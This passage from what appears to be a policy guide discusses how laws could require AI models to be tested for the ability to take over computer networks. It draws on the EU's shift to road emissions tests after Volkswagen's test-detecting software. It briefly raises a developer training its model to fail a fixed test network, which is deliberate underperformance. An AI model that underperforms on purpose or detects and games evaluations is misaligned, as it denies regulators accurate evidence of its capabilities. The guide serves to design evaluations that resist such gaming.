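Replacing a network can also relax the rule unintentionally. Suppose the law restricts any model that can take over the listed network. Heron 2 takes it over, so the authority swaps in a harder one. Heron 3, which is slightly better than Heron 2, fails on the harder network, so its developer may release it without restriction. The authority should instead add the harder network and keep the old one on the list, along with the restrictions it triggers. If the authority later decides that the old capability no longer justifies restrictions, perhaps because models that anyone can download already have it, it should announce and defend that decision.

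#### How the EU changed its car-emission tests

The EU had to replace its laboratory emissions test for cars because it no longer measured what it was meant to measure. For years, carmakers proved that their cars met pollution limits by running them on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds. They could tune a car to that pattern. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, published road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the legal limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test.

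The European Commission had been developing a road test since 2011. A technician attaches portable measuring equipment to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through a town, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic and weather vary within set bounds, which makes the test harder for a car's software to detect. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory. The EU kept laboratory testing, with an improved test, because it gives repeatable results that officials can compare. Diesel cars approved under the new rules later showed much lower emissions in roadside measurements.

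A 2007 regulation fixed the pollution limits and let the Commission adapt the test procedures, so the Commission could make the change without a new act of parliament. A drafter can divide an AI rule the same way, defining the harm and the pass threshold in the law and specifying the test networks in the technical standard.

The division caused a dispute, though. The Commission at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the limit on the road, or 168 milligrams, and planned to lower this to 1.5 times. It justified the margin partly by measurement uncertainty. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had in effect changed the limit, which it had no power to do. The Court of Justice overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it didn't settle whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. An AI authority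 that replaced a solved network with a harder one could face the same accusation, so the law should specify who may change the pass line and how.

Six years passed between the start of work on the road test and the first binding requirement, and an AI authority would have to work much faster. It also can't copy the road test directly, because driving through a town is legal and attacking a hospital's live network usually isn't. But it can vary its tests as the road test does. It could use one fixed network to compare models and a second whose layout, names and flaws change for every test. A developer could train its model to fail on the fixed network, but would find this much harder on the changing one.

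### Costs for smaller developers

Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months, and a company with ten employees can train one further on hacking and release the result. The law can instead reduce costs based on what a model can do.

The authority could pay for a first test on an easy network and record how many stages the model completes. A model that never gets past stage 3 of 32 could skip the remaining tests, but one that regularly reaches stage 28 would have to take them, even if it fails every run. Counting stages distinguishes these two models after a few runs, while counting successes scores both zero. The authority would first need to check, using models of known ability, that its cut-off rarely exempts a dangerous model.

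A developer could also concede that its model can take over a hospital network and protect the model accordingly, in which case nobody needs to pay for 59 runs. This wouldn't help a developer that wants to let anyone download the model, since it couldn't enforce any protection once the model was downloaded.

Shared software would reduce the cost of preparing for a test. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open platform with several ranges, covering attacks on websites and movement through company networks. The platform sets up the targets, records what the model does and checks the evidence of success. A small developer could use it to find faults in its scaffold before the official test. But any developer can train a model on an open platform, so failure there shouldn't count as evidence of inability under the clause.

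AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This could save a lot of computing if the evaluator sets the stopping rule before the first run and accounts for it when calculating the results.

### When to test again

According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), AISI has noted that jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases" and can come from extra computing power. A clause that applied only to new models would not cover these jumps, so the drafter should list the changes that require a new test.

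| Change | What the evaluator repeats |
|---|---|
| A new scaffold, new tools, or agents that can now cooperate | Network runs with the new set-up |
| Further training on code, hacking or long tasks | All capability tests |
| A much larger budget for customers, or a large price cut | Network runs and uplift study at the new budget |
| A change to refusals, filters or account checks | Safeguard tests |
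| A decision to let anyone download or retrain the model | All capability tests, including on a copy with extra training in hacking |
| A published result that contradicts the developer's claim | The contradicted test, within 30 days |
| Six months without a full test | All tests |

The six-month limit is a judgement, but NCSC advice gives it some support. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By that standard, an analysis could expire within a year.

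Barnett and Thiergart argue that forecasting a model's capabilities requires tracking everything that could raise them, including data quality, training methods and algorithms as well as computing power. They think this may be feasible if developers have to report these factors honestly. The clause could require each developer to log changes to these factors and send the log to the authority every month. An official would then learn that Heron had received extra training in hacking even if its developer considered the change minor.

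Developers may update a product every week, and it would be unreasonable to require a full test each time. For small changes, the evaluator could make ten runs on a familiar network and compare the average number of stages completed with the previous average. If the average rose by more than a preset margin, the evaluator would run the full test. The number of successes varies too much by chance in ten runs to be reliable for this check.

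Outsiders also build scaffolds, and the developer can't know about all of them. It would be unfair to punish a developer because a stranger's private scaffold made its model more capable. But once someone publishes such a result, the developer has no good reason to ignore it.

### When the evaluation is inconclusive

Some evaluations will neither support nor disprove the claim. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* states that in August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced this without waiting for a firm answer, and later classified the model as Critical.

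The illustrative clause needs a ninth paragraph to require such caution: "If the evidence does not support the claim, the developer shall protect the model as if it had the capability." Heron's developer, with ten failed runs, could then keep the model on its own servers behind strong safeguards, but couldn't let anyone download it until the other 49 runs were complete.

The opposite default, letting a developer release a model freely unless someone proved it dangerous, would reward the developer for ending the test early or choosing a network that nobody could solve. Under the ninth paragraph, an uninformative test costs the developer money, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better one. Barnett and Thiergart similarly say that evaluations are probably worth doing even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but that developers shouldn't then use the results to argue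 that a model is safe.

The ninth paragraph will restrict some harmless models and delay defenders' access to them. The authority can limit this damage by letting the developer give the model to vetted hospitals and security firms while testing continues. It should also find out why the result was inconclusive. If there were too few runs or the model refused, the developer can pay for more runs or supply a better version. If the authority's network was faulty, as Zero Energy's router was, the authority should pay for the repeat and give the developer a date by which it will finish.

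Some claims can't be settled by any available test. For instance, it may be impossible to show that a model acting alone couldn't break into a hospital's systems by an unfamiliar method. The protections would then stay in place indefinitely, which is a heavy burden on a developer whose model is harmless. A legislature could let the authority lift them after a fixed period without serious misuse, though the absence of known misuse is weak evidence when attackers hide what they do.

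### Signs of checklist testing

An official reading a submission for the first time can start with the signs in the table. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the official should ask the question before drawing a conclusion.

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The submission names a test but no harm | Which attack would this result rule out? |
| The only attacker is an amateur | What could professionals do with the model? |
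| The best models all score close to 100 per cent on the test, or all close to zero | Which known models does this test tell apart? |
| The number of runs is small and unexplained | Which success rate do the failures rule out? |
| The budget is the same as for last year's model | What happens to the score if the budget doubles? |
| Every listed difference from real networks makes the attack easier in the test | Which differences made it harder? |
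| The text is nearly identical to the previous model's submission | What changed in the model, and who checked? |
| The conclusion is "we found no evidence of risk" | What evidence could this test have found? |
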